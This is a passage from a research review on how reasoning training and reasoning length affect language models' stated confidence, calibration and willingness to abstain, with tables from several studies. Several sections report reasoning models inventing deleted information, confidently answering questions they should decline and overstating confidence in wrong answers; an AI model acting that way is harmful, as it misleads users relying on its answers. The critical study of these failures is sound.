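Without one of the two rows, the count falls from 33 of 36 settings to 27 of 30. It falls to 26 of 30 if we count only settings in which the reasoning model was better on every measure, because R1-Distill-Qwen had a slightly worse ECE than its counterpart on the mathematical MMLU-Pro questions (0.105 against 0.094).

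The 30 settings are also not independent of each other. Several share the same counterpart and questions, and OR1-Preview is a further-trained version of R1-Distill-Qwen. The result is more accurately described as consistent in a few model families.

The suspect repeated row also matters because Qwen3 is the only pair in which the same weights produced answers with and without thinking. In the check that used verbal labels without percentages, turning thinking on lowered Qwen3's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778, so the finding for Qwen3 doesn't depend on that row.

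### Which parts of the chain of thought help

To see when calibration improves, Yoon and colleagues cut off each chain of thought at 10% steps, from 0% to 100% of its length, and had the model give an answer and a confidence at each point. They used the two trivia sets, where accuracy stayed fairly stable at every cutoff. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as more of their reasoning was included, and the trends were statistically significant on nearly all the measures. The ordinary models showed no such improvement, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best with no reasoning included.

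The researchers then removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's chains of thought and had the model answer again. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did most of the editing. In one version it deleted expressions of doubt such as "I think" and "maybe". In another it deleted alternatives and backtracking, and kept only the text that supported the final answer. The researchers inspected 100 edited examples of each kind, and at least 91 met their criteria. On TriviaQA the results were:

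| Chain of thought | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage assessing confidence | 0.722 | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.763 |
| Without expressions of doubt | 0.726 | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 |

Removing alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning almost quadrupled the ECE without reducing accuracy. Explicit thinking about confidence mattered much less. The model's stated confidence apparently depends largely on how the search for an answer went. If the reasoning covers three Athenian reformers and rules out two, that is a reason to trust the third. An edited text that mentions only one reformer doesn't show that there were other candidates.

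Deleting expressions of doubt made the model more overconfident. Its AUROC still rose, because it gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 65% were mostly wrong.

The experiment used one model, and the edits removed more than one thing at a time. Cutting the alternatives also made the text much shorter and removed most of the expressions of doubt. Still, the training and questions stayed the same, so the change in calibration must come from the text the model read.

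Yoon and colleagues also put three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning into the prompts of three ordinary models, and all three became better calibrated on both trivia sets. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. The 0.150 came from a two-step prompt, and GLM-4's ECE was only 0.084 with the single prompt from the main experiment. Compared with the single-prompt results, the examples still improved 17 of the 18 figures (three models, two question sets, three measures). Some of the gain may have come from seeing worked examples of any kind, since the ordinary models had no examples in the runs used for comparison.

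More reasoning did not always improve calibration. Adding the word "Wait," to the end of a finished chain of thought, so that the model continued, did not reliably help, and Mei and colleagues found that deeper reasoning could increase overconfidence. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), which analysed 15,282 chains of thought from 15 models, also gives reason not to equate visible self-doubt with reliability. Training models to reason made them correct themselves and acknowledge uncertainty more often, but other behaviours were more strongly associated with correct answers. Acknowledging uncertainty often had no association with correctness, or a negative one. A negative association can still help calibration if the model lowers its stated confidence when it expresses doubt.

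### Better calibration on mathematics, fewer "I don't know" answers on facts

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, distinguished two ways of training a reasoning model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples, in this case long chains of thought from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and training rewards the successful ones. The study compared ordinary models with models at each stage, at three sizes, and asked them to state their confidence as a percentage. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning models were R1-Distill-Qwen (fine-tuning only) and Skywork-OR1 (fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning). Yoon and colleagues also tested both of these models.

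AIME is a mathematics competition. SimpleQA and FreshQA contain factual questions, and those in SimpleQA are very hard for models of this size.

| | Qwen2.5-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME: accuracy | 9.7% | 65.7% | 51.3% |
| AIME: ECE | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 |
| AIME: AUROC | 0.695 | 0.813 | 0.928 |
| SimpleQA: accuracy | 5.3% | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| SimpleQA: ECE | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 |
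| SimpleQA: AUROC | 0.615 | 0.611 | 0.615 |
| SimpleQA and FreshQA: questions not attempted | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |

Most of the improvement in R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on AIME came from solving more problems. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and the two are equal for a model that is overconfident throughout. If both models were overconfident throughout, average confidence rose only from about 85% for Qwen2.5-Instruct to about 90% for R1-Distill-Qwen, while accuracy rose by 56 percentage points. By contrast, Skywork-OR1's average confidence was at most 70%, and its ECE improved even though it solved fewer problems than R1-Distill-Qwen. AUROC rose at both stages, so the models' confidence scores also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

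None of this carried over to SimpleQA. The AUROC stayed at about 0.61, and ECE got worse after fine-tuning, then returned to its starting level after reinforcement learning. The number of questions not attempted fell by about 97%.

These ECE figures cover only the questions a model attempted, so an ordinary model that declines its hardest questions is scored on an easier set. Zeng and colleagues therefore compared the 32B models on the questions from both factual sets that all of them had attempted. Accuracy on these was nearly equal, at about 17%, and ECE was 0.591 for Qwen2.5-Instruct, 0.640 for R1-Distill-Qwen and 0.600 for Skywork-OR1. The difference in attempted questions therefore accounts for part of the apparent deterioration, but not all of it.

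The questions that only the reasoning models attempted are more informative about self-knowledge. R1-Distill-Qwen got 3.7% of them right, with an ECE of 0.717, which implies an average confidence of up to 75%. It confidently gave wrong answers to nearly all of these questions, which the non-reasoning model had been right to decline.

DeepSeek's much larger models did better. The reasoning model R1 had a lower ECE than the ordinary model V3 on both factual sets (0.324 against 0.515 on SimpleQA). But it too declined far fewer questions, 81 compared with 480. Zeng and colleagues note, however, that OpenAI researchers found the reasoning model o1 better calibrated than GPT-4o on factual questions, and that o1 also declined more often.

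### AbstentionBench

Zeng and colleagues counted refusals on questions that have answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) focuses on questions that models should not answer directly. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight is not given. The benchmark combines 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 questions in total. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on opinion. Others omit necessary details, leave the user's intention unclear or concern events after the model's training.

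The researchers also built unanswerable versions of mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question, and kept the originals to check for needless refusals. Their main measure, abstention recall, corresponds to the proper refusal rate defined earlier. Saying "I don't know", asking for the missing detail and correcting the premise all count as abstention. A small language model judged the replies and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time.

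Two pairs of models tested the effect of reasoning training:

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Average accuracy | Average abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct → s1.1 32B | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.71 → 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct → DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.66 → 0.46 |

The study's main finding is that reasoning training reduces abstention by 24% on average. This figure matches the mean of the two drops, 28 and 20 percentage points. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that it comes from only two pairs of models. The drop also appeared on mathematics and science questions, where the reasoning models often made up the information the researchers had deleted.

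The researchers may have made the drop larger by adding the words "Final Answer:" between a reasoning model's chain of thought and its reply, since those words could encourage a definite answer.

*AbstentionBench* also includes Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, lowered average abstention recall only from 0.53 to 0.51 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.67 to 0.66 in the 70-billion-parameter one. The models before and after this stage differ much less than the two pairs in the table, and the effect is much smaller. But this stage did not train Tülu to write long chains of thought like R1's, so training of that kind could still have a larger effect.

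### What a pair of models can show

When a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model share a base model, size and pretraining can't explain a difference in their calibration, but anything that changed after pretraining could. The reasoning model was trained on different examples and with a different reward, and it also writes at greater length.

This matters most for the results on abstention. The Qwen-based reasoning models in the study by Zeng and colleagues started from the raw base model, so they missed the later training that made Qwen2.5-Instruct a general assistant and may have taught it to say "I don't know". In *AbstentionBench*, the reasoning models started from finished assistants, but fine-tuning on problems that all have answers could have overwritten their tendency to decline to answer. In either case, abstention might have fallen just as much if the models had never written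 a chain of thought.

Switching thinking on or off in a model such as Qwen3 leaves the weights unchanged, but the developer has trained both modes and may have taught them to decline to answer at different rates. Editing the chain of thought within one mode avoids this problem, so the removal experiment by Yoon and colleagues is the best evidence in these studies that the reasoning text itself improves stated confidence. None of the studies includes an equally well-controlled experiment showing that reasoning text reduces abstention.

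### Results from 2026

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found a large advantage for reasoning models in a preregistered analysis. Their new test, LifeEval, gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the correct probability, so the researchers can vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question.

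Five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 on this test, compared with 0.150 for six chat models. The two groups' guesses were about equally likely to be right (54.2% for reasoning models and 52.8% for chat models), but average confidence was 53.5% for the reasoning models and 66.5% for the chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models.

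However, the two groups are not matched pairs of models, and the chat group includes older and much smaller ones, such as Claude Haiku 3 and Llama 3.1 8B. LifeEval also suits reasoning unusually well, because a model can work out the probability from what it knows about life expectancy, which it can't do for a half-remembered date. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences between ordinary and reasoning models on short factual questions, including TriviaQA. Reasoning models can still be badly overconfident about facts. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) measured an ECE of 0.178 for Qwen3-14B on one group of factual questions and 0.542 on another, before any training to improve calibration.

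Newer results on abstention are mixed. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), turning on thinking made Qwen models slightly more accurate on medical questions and slightly less likely to abstain. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tested models on questions about videos that don't contain the answer. With thinking on, the share of these questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer rose by 4 to 13 percentage points, but the thinking version of Qwen3-VL declined fewer than the ordinary version under the standard prompt. Reducing Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning budget barely changed its overall score. Reasoning evidently doesn't push every model towards answering, and *TRAPSBench* concludes that the effect depends on how developers trained the model.

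### How confidence can improve while refusals fall

A model can get better at declining questions it would get wrong while getting worse at stating accurate probabilities, or the reverse. Suppose two models each know the answers to 40 of 100 questions. Model A declines 30 questions it would have got wrong and states 90% confidence in its other 70 answers, of which 40 are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.90 − 0.57 = 0.33. Model B never declines. It states 80% confidence in 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 10% in the other 50, which are all wrong, so its ECE is 0.05.

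By the usual measures, B's stated confidence is much better than A's, but A is much better at abstaining. A reader who sees B's confidence can avoid 50 of its 60 mistakes by ignoring every answer below 50%, while a reader who sees only the answers gets all 60.

DeepSeek-R1 resembles model B in a weaker form. On the factual questions that V3 declined and R1 attempted, R1 was right 11.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.371. Its average confidence was therefore at most 49%, which is far too high but still low enough for a user to see that the answers were doubtful. The prompt also asked every model for its "best guess", so it was reasonable to give a doubtful answer with low confidence.

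Training can produce this combination, because rewarding only correct final answers encourages guessing, just as accuracy-only benchmarks do. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* argues that such training discourages models from declining to answer across all the training questions. The reward discourages a model from acting on its sense of what is doubtful but gives it no reason to lose that sense.

The chains of thought fit this explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models expressed more uncertainty in their reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain. According to *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), they often detect that information is missing, then invent a default assumption and answer confidently. A two-sentence instruction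 that allowed abstention but added no facts or hints changed this behaviour markedly. In *AbstentionBench*, a prompt describing when to abstain also raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in needless refusals.

But confidence and refusal are not completely separate. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether it would answer or abstain than of whether its answer was right, including in reasoning models. If stated confidence partly reflects a model's decision to answer, training the model to answer more often could also raise the confidence it states. That would help explain why R1-Distill-Qwen was so confident on questions it almost always got wrong.

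## Experiments that vary how long a model reasons

Comparing a model with thinking switched on and off measures its calibration at only two reasoning lengths. Suppose a model's ECE is 0.30 without reasoning and 0.10 with 8,000 tokens of reasoning. The error may have fallen steadily, or it may have dropped to 0.05 at 500 tokens and then risen. In the second case the model would be better calibrated with 500 tokens than with 8,000, which only a test at several lengths could reveal. Such a test separates the effect of reasoning at all from the effect of reasoning for longer. Comparing only nonzero lengths also avoids comparing two modes that the developer trained separately.

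Researchers have to set the length of the reasoning themselves, because a model left to choose tends to write more on harder questions. Zeng and colleagues found that longer chains of thought were associated with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, with an especially large drop in confidence in DeepSeek-R1. The extra text may not have caused either, since harder questions could lead to longer reasoning, more errors and lower confidence.

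Experiments vary reasoning length by changing the developer's effort setting or token budget, by cutting the reasoning off or forcing the model to continue, or by asking for more or less reasoning in the prompt. Accuracy usually changes with length, so ECE is as hard to interpret here as in the paired comparisons. The most useful results come from questions where accuracy stays about the same.

### The first few hundred tokens

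Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, directly controlled how long a model reasoned. They posed 270 questions on facts and mathematics to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. When the model reached its reasoning budget, they ended its reasoning and had it state an answer and a confidence. If it stopped early, they added "Wait" to make it continue.

They compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, a relative of consistency-based confidence. This method samples ten answers without reasoning, groups those that mean the same and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. Ten short answers cost about as many tokens as one answer with a short chain of thought:

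| Method | Facts: accuracy | Facts: AUROC | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence, about 220 tokens of reasoning | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The results on factual questions are more informative. Reasoning barely changed how many answers were right, but it made stated confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Across all the questions, average confidence stayed near 95% for correct answers as the reasoning got longer, but fell to about 80% for wrong ones. That is still far too high for wrong answers, so discrimination improved much more than calibration.

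Podolak and Verma conclude that the reasoning model has no hidden sense of its own confidence and has to explore possible answers in writing first. To support this, they had GPT-4o-mini estimate the uncertainty from the chains of thought alone. With about 3,400 tokens to read, its AUROC was 0.841, against 0.851 for the reasoning model's own stated confidence. This shows that the text contains most of the useful signal, but it doesn't rule out that the network has some before it starts writing. The P(IK) experiments of 2022 suggest that it does, since they predicted success from the question alone. A trained classifier may be able to read something from a model's activations that the model can't state.

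### From low to high effort

Mei and colleagues tested whether more reasoning helps models that already reason. Their study, published at the EACL conference in 2026, covers four models from around the start of 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The questions come from five datasets. ARC-Challenge and MMLU are now easy for such models, which got more than 90% right. StrategyQA questions require combining several facts, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA contains questions about obscure facts, on which every model scored below 40%.

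All four models were generally overconfident, with most stated confidences above 85%. Their ECE on a dataset depended heavily on how many questions they got right. Across the five datasets, the correlation between accuracy and ECE was −1 for Gemini, nearly as strong for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, and −0.69 for Claude. One would expect a correlation of −1 from the model in the first section that always gives 90% as its confidence.

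The main experiment used only Claude and o3-mini because the researchers could not control the other models' reasoning length well enough. They ran o3-mini at OpenAI's low, medium and high effort settings, estimated how many tokens each setting represented, and gave Claude matching token budgets. They then averaged the two models' results.

On GPQA, going from low to high reasoning effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more.

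In the abstract, Mei and colleagues write that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning", but in the results section they write that deeper reasoning on average brought "higher accuracies and better calibration". The GPQA figures show how both statements can be partly true. If the models were overconfident throughout, their ECE was average confidence minus accuracy. If the published changes are in percentage points, average confidence must then have risen by about 5 points while accuracy rose by about 11, so the gap shrank even though the models became more confident. On SimpleQA, the models became more confident with little improvement in accuracy.

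Differences in the range of reasoning tested and the measure used may explain why the SimpleQA result seems to conflict with the gains Podolak and Verma found on factual questions. Podolak and Verma started from no reasoning and measured discrimination, while Mei and colleagues started from a working reasoning model and measured ECE without reporting AUROC. If extra reasoning added five points to every stated confidence, an overconfident model's ECE would get worse but its AUROC would stay the same. Most of the benefit may also come from the first stretch of reasoning, which would fit Yoon and colleagues' finding that forcing a finished chain of thought to continue didn't reliably improve calibration.

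Another result from Mei and colleagues suggests that calibration depends on what the model writes as well as how much. They tried four prompts, one of which asked for five guesses with a confidence for each. With this prompt, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini had lower calibration errors than with the other prompts, and their accuracy stayed roughly the same. Claude's accuracy and calibration were both worse with it.

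### Confidence on questions the models always get wrong

To support the claim of growing overconfidence, Mei and colleagues picked out the questions that a model got wrong at all three effort levels. On those questions, o3-mini's ECE rose by 7 percentage points from low to high effort, and Claude's rose by 2.

ECE has a special meaning on such a set. Every answer is wrong, so the accuracy in every bin is zero and the formula reduces to

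$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|0 - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| = \text{mean confidence}.$$

The result therefore means that the models' average confidence in these wrong answers rose by 7 and 2 points. This increase matters because users suffer most from confident mistakes, but it isn't evidence of worse calibration.

A model can become more confident in answers it keeps getting wrong while staying perfectly calibrated overall. Suppose it answers ten questions with 50% confidence each and gets five right. With more reasoning, it gets eight right, including the original five, and gives all ten answers 80% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated both times, but ECE computed on only the two questions it got wrong both times rises from 0.50 to 0.80.

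The reliability diagrams, which include right and wrong answers from all five datasets, provide stronger evidence. As effort increased, ECE improved on average, but more answers received confidences between 90% and 95%, and a smaller share of the answers in that range were right.

### Newer models at three effort levels

The models in that experiment are now several generations old. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on nine newer reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious or of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. For each question, the model gave an estimate and a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time.

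The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level. At higher effort, the models expressed somewhat more uncertainty by giving wider intervals relative to their estimates, but this share did not change significantly when the reasoning models were pooled. The difference between models was much larger. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, while those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so only 9.5% of the time.

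This study also shows that changing the reasoning budget can change which questions are compared. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model had 2,000 tokens, often used them all before answering, and gave no valid answer to 88.8% of the questions. Its median error on the rest was 5.9%. At high effort it answered every question, with a median error of 24.2%. Hobor and colleagues attribute the lower error at low effort to the few answered questions being easier. Mei and colleagues had a milder problem in the opposite direction, with their models more often failing to answer in the required format when they reasoned more, especially on GPQA.

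### A second pass that looks for flaws

A model can also examine its reasoning after it answers, instead of reasoning for longer beforehand. Mei and colleagues tested this with Claude, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini on the three harder datasets. In a new session, each model received the question, its earlier reasoning and its answer. It then gave a new confidence in that answer, but could not change the answer.

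The researchers wrote three versions of the instruction. The first asked the model to think about the reasoning and state its confidence. The second told it to identify flaws in the reasoning. The third did the same but left out the confidence from the first pass.

In one SimpleQA example, a model had to name the year Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from Richard Serra. It answered 1961 with 75% confidence, reasoning from Serra's age and early career. The correct year is 1969. When told to look for flaws, the model noted that it had relied on rough biographical guesses, and lowered its confidence to 20%.

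Averaged over the three models, the neutral instruction raised ECE slightly, while both flaw-finding instructions lowered it, most of all on SimpleQA. The one exception was StrategyQA, where the third instruction raised it. Individually, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, but Claude became worse, particularly on StrategyQA and SimpleQA. The share of Claude's answers with a confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

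A GPQA chemistry question that both o3-mini and Claude got wrong illustrates the difference. o3-mini's confidence started at 95% and stayed there under the neutral instruction, but dropped to 75% and 80% under the two instructions to find flaws. Claude's confidence rose from 90% to 95% under all three because it rechecked its argument and found nothing wrong.

The improvement in o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 may reflect a uniform drop in confidence rather than self-knowledge. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right on 40% has an ECE of 0.50. If an instruction to find flaws makes it say 70% every time, its ECE falls to 0.30, although it still can't tell which answers are wrong. This explanation fits the findings that the neutral instruction didn't help and that the harshest one made ECE worse on StrategyQA, where the models were more often right. The Serra example better fits the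 more favourable explanation that the model found a real weakness. Comparing AUROC before and after the second pass would help decide between the two, since a uniform drop in confidence would not change it.

The second pass is a better experiment than longer reasoning in one respect, because the answer stays fixed. The value-of-information result from the theory section therefore applies, and an ideal forecaster's expected Brier score could not get worse. Mei and colleagues report only ECE and the maximum calibration error, neither of which has that guarantee. Still, Claude's growing confidence in its own arguments looks like the entrenchment that He and colleagues measured with their martingale test.

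### Predicting experts' confidence in climate statements

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) measures how well models predict experts' confidence in scientific statements, rather than how well they judge their own answers. The statements come from the latest reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The scientists who write these reports mark many findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence, based on the evidence and how far experts agree. The researchers removed the labels from 300 statements and asked models to predict them.

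The best model without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted 48.7% of the labels correctly. Guessing at random would give 25%, and three people without climate expertise managed 36.2%. Two older models that don't reason, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, reached 45.0% and 44.0%, so any advantage from reasoning was small. A much smaller language model that the researchers trained on the other 7,794 statements scored highest, at 53.7%.

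To study length, Lacombe and colleagues varied the token budget of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Reasoning budget (tokens) | Labels predicted correctly | Number out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% | 125 |
| 64–192 (best result) | 45.0% | 135 |
| 768 (worst result) | 35.7% | 107 |
| 24,576 (maximum) | 41.7% | 125 |

They conclude that longer reasoning "consistently impairs" calibration, but accuracy rose, fell and then returned to where it started. With 300 statements, the margin of error on each figure is between five and six percentage points, so the early gain of ten statements could easily be chance. The later drop of 28 statements is harder to attribute to chance, although it was measured at the lowest of many points.

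The researchers repeated the test with 1,053 substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. Accuracy fell from 66.9% without reasoning to 62.4% as soon as the model reasoned, and was 62.2% at the maximum reasoning budget.

Lacombe and colleagues also report growing overconfidence. They number the four IPCC labels from 0 to 3 and compare the model's average with the experts'. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average was 6% too high without reasoning and 21.3% too high with 384 reasoning tokens. On the cancer data, it went from 15.6% too high without reasoning to 35.6% too high with 320 tokens. Both token budgets are near the bottom of the range, so the figures do not show that overconfidence kept growing up to 24,576 tokens.

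"Overconfidence" here means that the model overestimates how sure the experts are, not that it is too sure of its own answer. One of the 300 statements predicts that sea level will rise by 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming stays at 1.5°C, and the IPCC assigns this low confidence. A model that answered "high" would count as overconfident even if it knew it was guessing. Lacombe and colleagues did not ask the models how likely their labels were to be right, so the experiment can't show whether the models knew when they were wrong.

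Some of the labels can be guessed from the wording of the statements. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 all 300 statements at once, it wrote a short program that chose "medium" for statements containing "suggest", "low" for those containing "unlikely", and so on. The program got 40.7% right, more than the human volunteers did.

### Whether search simply found the labels

With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the climate statements rose from 48.7% to 89.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this as a sign that access to evidence matters more than reasoning, but the search may have found the answers directly.

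Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) built the dataset introduced in *CLIMATEX* by downloading the public IPCC reports and using a program to pick out every sentence that ended with a confidence label in brackets. Anyone who searches for one of these sentences and finds the report will therefore see the label right after it. The researchers also published the whole dataset online, with the labels.

The researchers had already suspected something similar in models without search. In 2023, GPT-3.5's predictions followed the experts' labels about twice as closely for the report published before its training data ended as for the two published later. The reports cover different subjects, which could explain part of the gap, but the researchers thought the gap strongly suggested that the model was recalling the text.

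The 2025 experiment did not control for this. The researchers could have blocked the IPCC's website and copies of its reports, checked whether the retrieved pages contained the label, or used assessments that were not yet public. Without such a control, the most likely explanation for most of the jump is that the models looked up the label. It would be surprising if models could reproduce almost nine in ten expert judgements from the underlying evidence, when a model trained on thousands of examples reproduced little more than half.

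Hobor and colleagues got the opposite result when they asked about statistics they had calculated from raw data, so that the exact figures would not appear in published sources. In a small trial at low effort, web search made the estimates significantly worse overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were less accurate with search, and only GPT-5.2 seemed to benefit, though not significantly.

### Budgets set by the wording of the prompt

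*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes that calibration first improves and then worsens as a model reasons for longer. The paper's explanation is that the model settles on an answer early and builds every later sentence on it. The text becomes more coherent, which raises the model's confidence, but the answer is no more likely to be right.

The researchers tested this with 47 trick questions, such as how many days a frog needs to climb a wall if it slips back every night. Llama-3.1-8B answered them under four instructions: answer directly, write two or three sentences first, work step by step, or explore several approaches and check its work. Afterwards it rated its confidence from 0 to 1. The researchers tested the larger Llama-3.3-70B only with direct answers, so they couldn't measure how reasoning length affects it.

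The table gives the published figures for the smaller model, plus its average confidence, which is the sum of accuracy and the overconfidence gap:

| Instruction | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap | Average confidence | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.461 | 0.493 | 0.954 | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 0.732 | 0.249 | 0.981 | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 0.653 | 0.336 | 0.989 | 0.050 |
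| Several approaches and checking | 0.739 | 0.245 | 0.984 | 0.015 |

The published ECE values can't be right. Hiremath and Hiremath use the standard formula, under which ECE is never smaller than the overconfidence gap, so the ECE for direct answers must be at least 0.493, more than ten times the published 0.044. Their program may have left out answers with a confidence of exactly 1, which is an easy mistake to make when defining the bins and would remove many of this model's answers. The evidence for a rise and fall in calibration error consists of these ECE values, so it has to be disregarded.

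The other columns are consistent with each other, and they give little support to the theory. The model's confidence was close to the maximum under all four instructions and rose by only about three points from the first to the last. Its accuracy rose by 28 points, so its overconfidence halved. Such a large gain in accuracy also means that the model can't have stuck to its first answers as firmly as the theory assumes. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models can change their answers partway through.

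Even these figures are uncertain, because only 574 of 1,368 responses contained a usable answer and confidence. Hiremath and Hiremath point out that a model may be more likely to hedge or give no number when it is unsure, which would leave too many confident answers in the data. They add that the share of usable responses may differ between instructions.

Setting the budget through the prompt can also change how the model reasons. The last instruction asks for several approaches and a check, not just more text. In the removal experiment by Yoon and colleagues, alternatives and backtracking mattered most for calibration. Any improvement under the last instruction could therefore come from considering alternatives, and longer reasoning that only elaborated on the first idea might not produce it. A token budget leaves the instruction unchanged, but it can cut the model off before it has finished.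 The cleanest test would hold the length fixed and vary the number of alternatives the model considers, then do the reverse.

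## Experiments that control which documents a model is given

A search engine may give a model the answer or a passage that supports a wrong answer, and it always makes the input longer. When web search nearly doubled Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the climate statements, for instance, the model had probably just found the labels. Researchers can separate these effects by choosing the passages themselves.

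Controlling which documents a model is given can show what its confidence depends on. If confidence depends on whether the documents contain the answer, a passage without the answer shouldn't raise it. If it depends on having documents at all, any passage will raise it. And if it depends on what the model learned in training, it should stay high for familiar facts even when the documents are useless. A well-calibrated model's confidence would depend on its own knowledge and on any answer in the documents, but not on simply having been given text.

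### Mixing relevant and irrelevant passages

To find out what their models already knew, Zhou and colleagues first asked them short factual questions without documents and checked both each model's most likely answer and its randomly sampled answers. They sorted the questions into highly known, maybe known, weakly known and unknown. In their scheme, a model should answer the highly known and maybe known questions and refuse the rest.

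Next, the researchers placed passages before the same questions. Relevant passages contained the answer. To find irrelevant ones, they searched for text that resembled the question in wording and meaning but lacked the answer. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) for two kinds of confidence: agreement among 16 samples, and a number the model states with a single answer.

| | No documents | Ten irrelevant | One relevant, nine irrelevant | Five of each |
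|---|---|---|---|---|
| English: agreement | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 | 0.010 |
| English: stated confidence | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 | 0.023 |
| Chinese: agreement | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.078 | 0.150 |
| Chinese: stated confidence | 0.477 | 0.441 | 0.119 | 0.242 |

The models have about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers tested each model family in the language in which it has more knowledge, LLaMA in English and Qwen in Chinese. A difference between the English and Chinese rows could therefore come from the language, the questions or the model.

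When confidence was measured by agreement among samples, adding ten irrelevant passages worsened the English score from 0.127 to 0.192. An ideal forecaster would have ignored them and kept its earlier score. One relevant passage among nine irrelevant ones improved the score to 0.026, and adding ten more irrelevant passages hardly changed it (0.028). Zhou and colleagues call the models extremely well calibrated when a relevant passage is present, but a model whose samples always agreed would also score 0.026 if it were right 97.4% of the time. The low score shows that the model could find the answer in the passages, but it is weak evidence that the model was less confident on the few questions it still got wrong.

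Scores for stated confidence moved the other way. With ten irrelevant passages, the English score improved from 0.445 to 0.139. All four prompts for stated confidence gave better scores with ten irrelevant passages than with none, in both languages. Five measures computed from repeated samples all gave worse scores in English, and four of the five did in Chinese. A researcher who used only one type of confidence would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion about irrelevant documents from a researcher who used only the other.

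A likely reason is that the model detects that the passages don't help and so states lower confidence, while its samples still agree on a wrong name from one of the passages. A score of 0.445 is much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50%, so without documents the model must have been confidently wrong very often. Lowering its confidence on every answer would have improved the score a great deal, even if the model could not distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

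Stated confidence was also erratic. In English, it scored worse with one relevant passage among nine irrelevant ones (0.208) than with no relevant passage, but improved to 0.042 with one relevant passage among nineteen. It is hard to see why more noise should help that much.

### Refusing questions the model can answer

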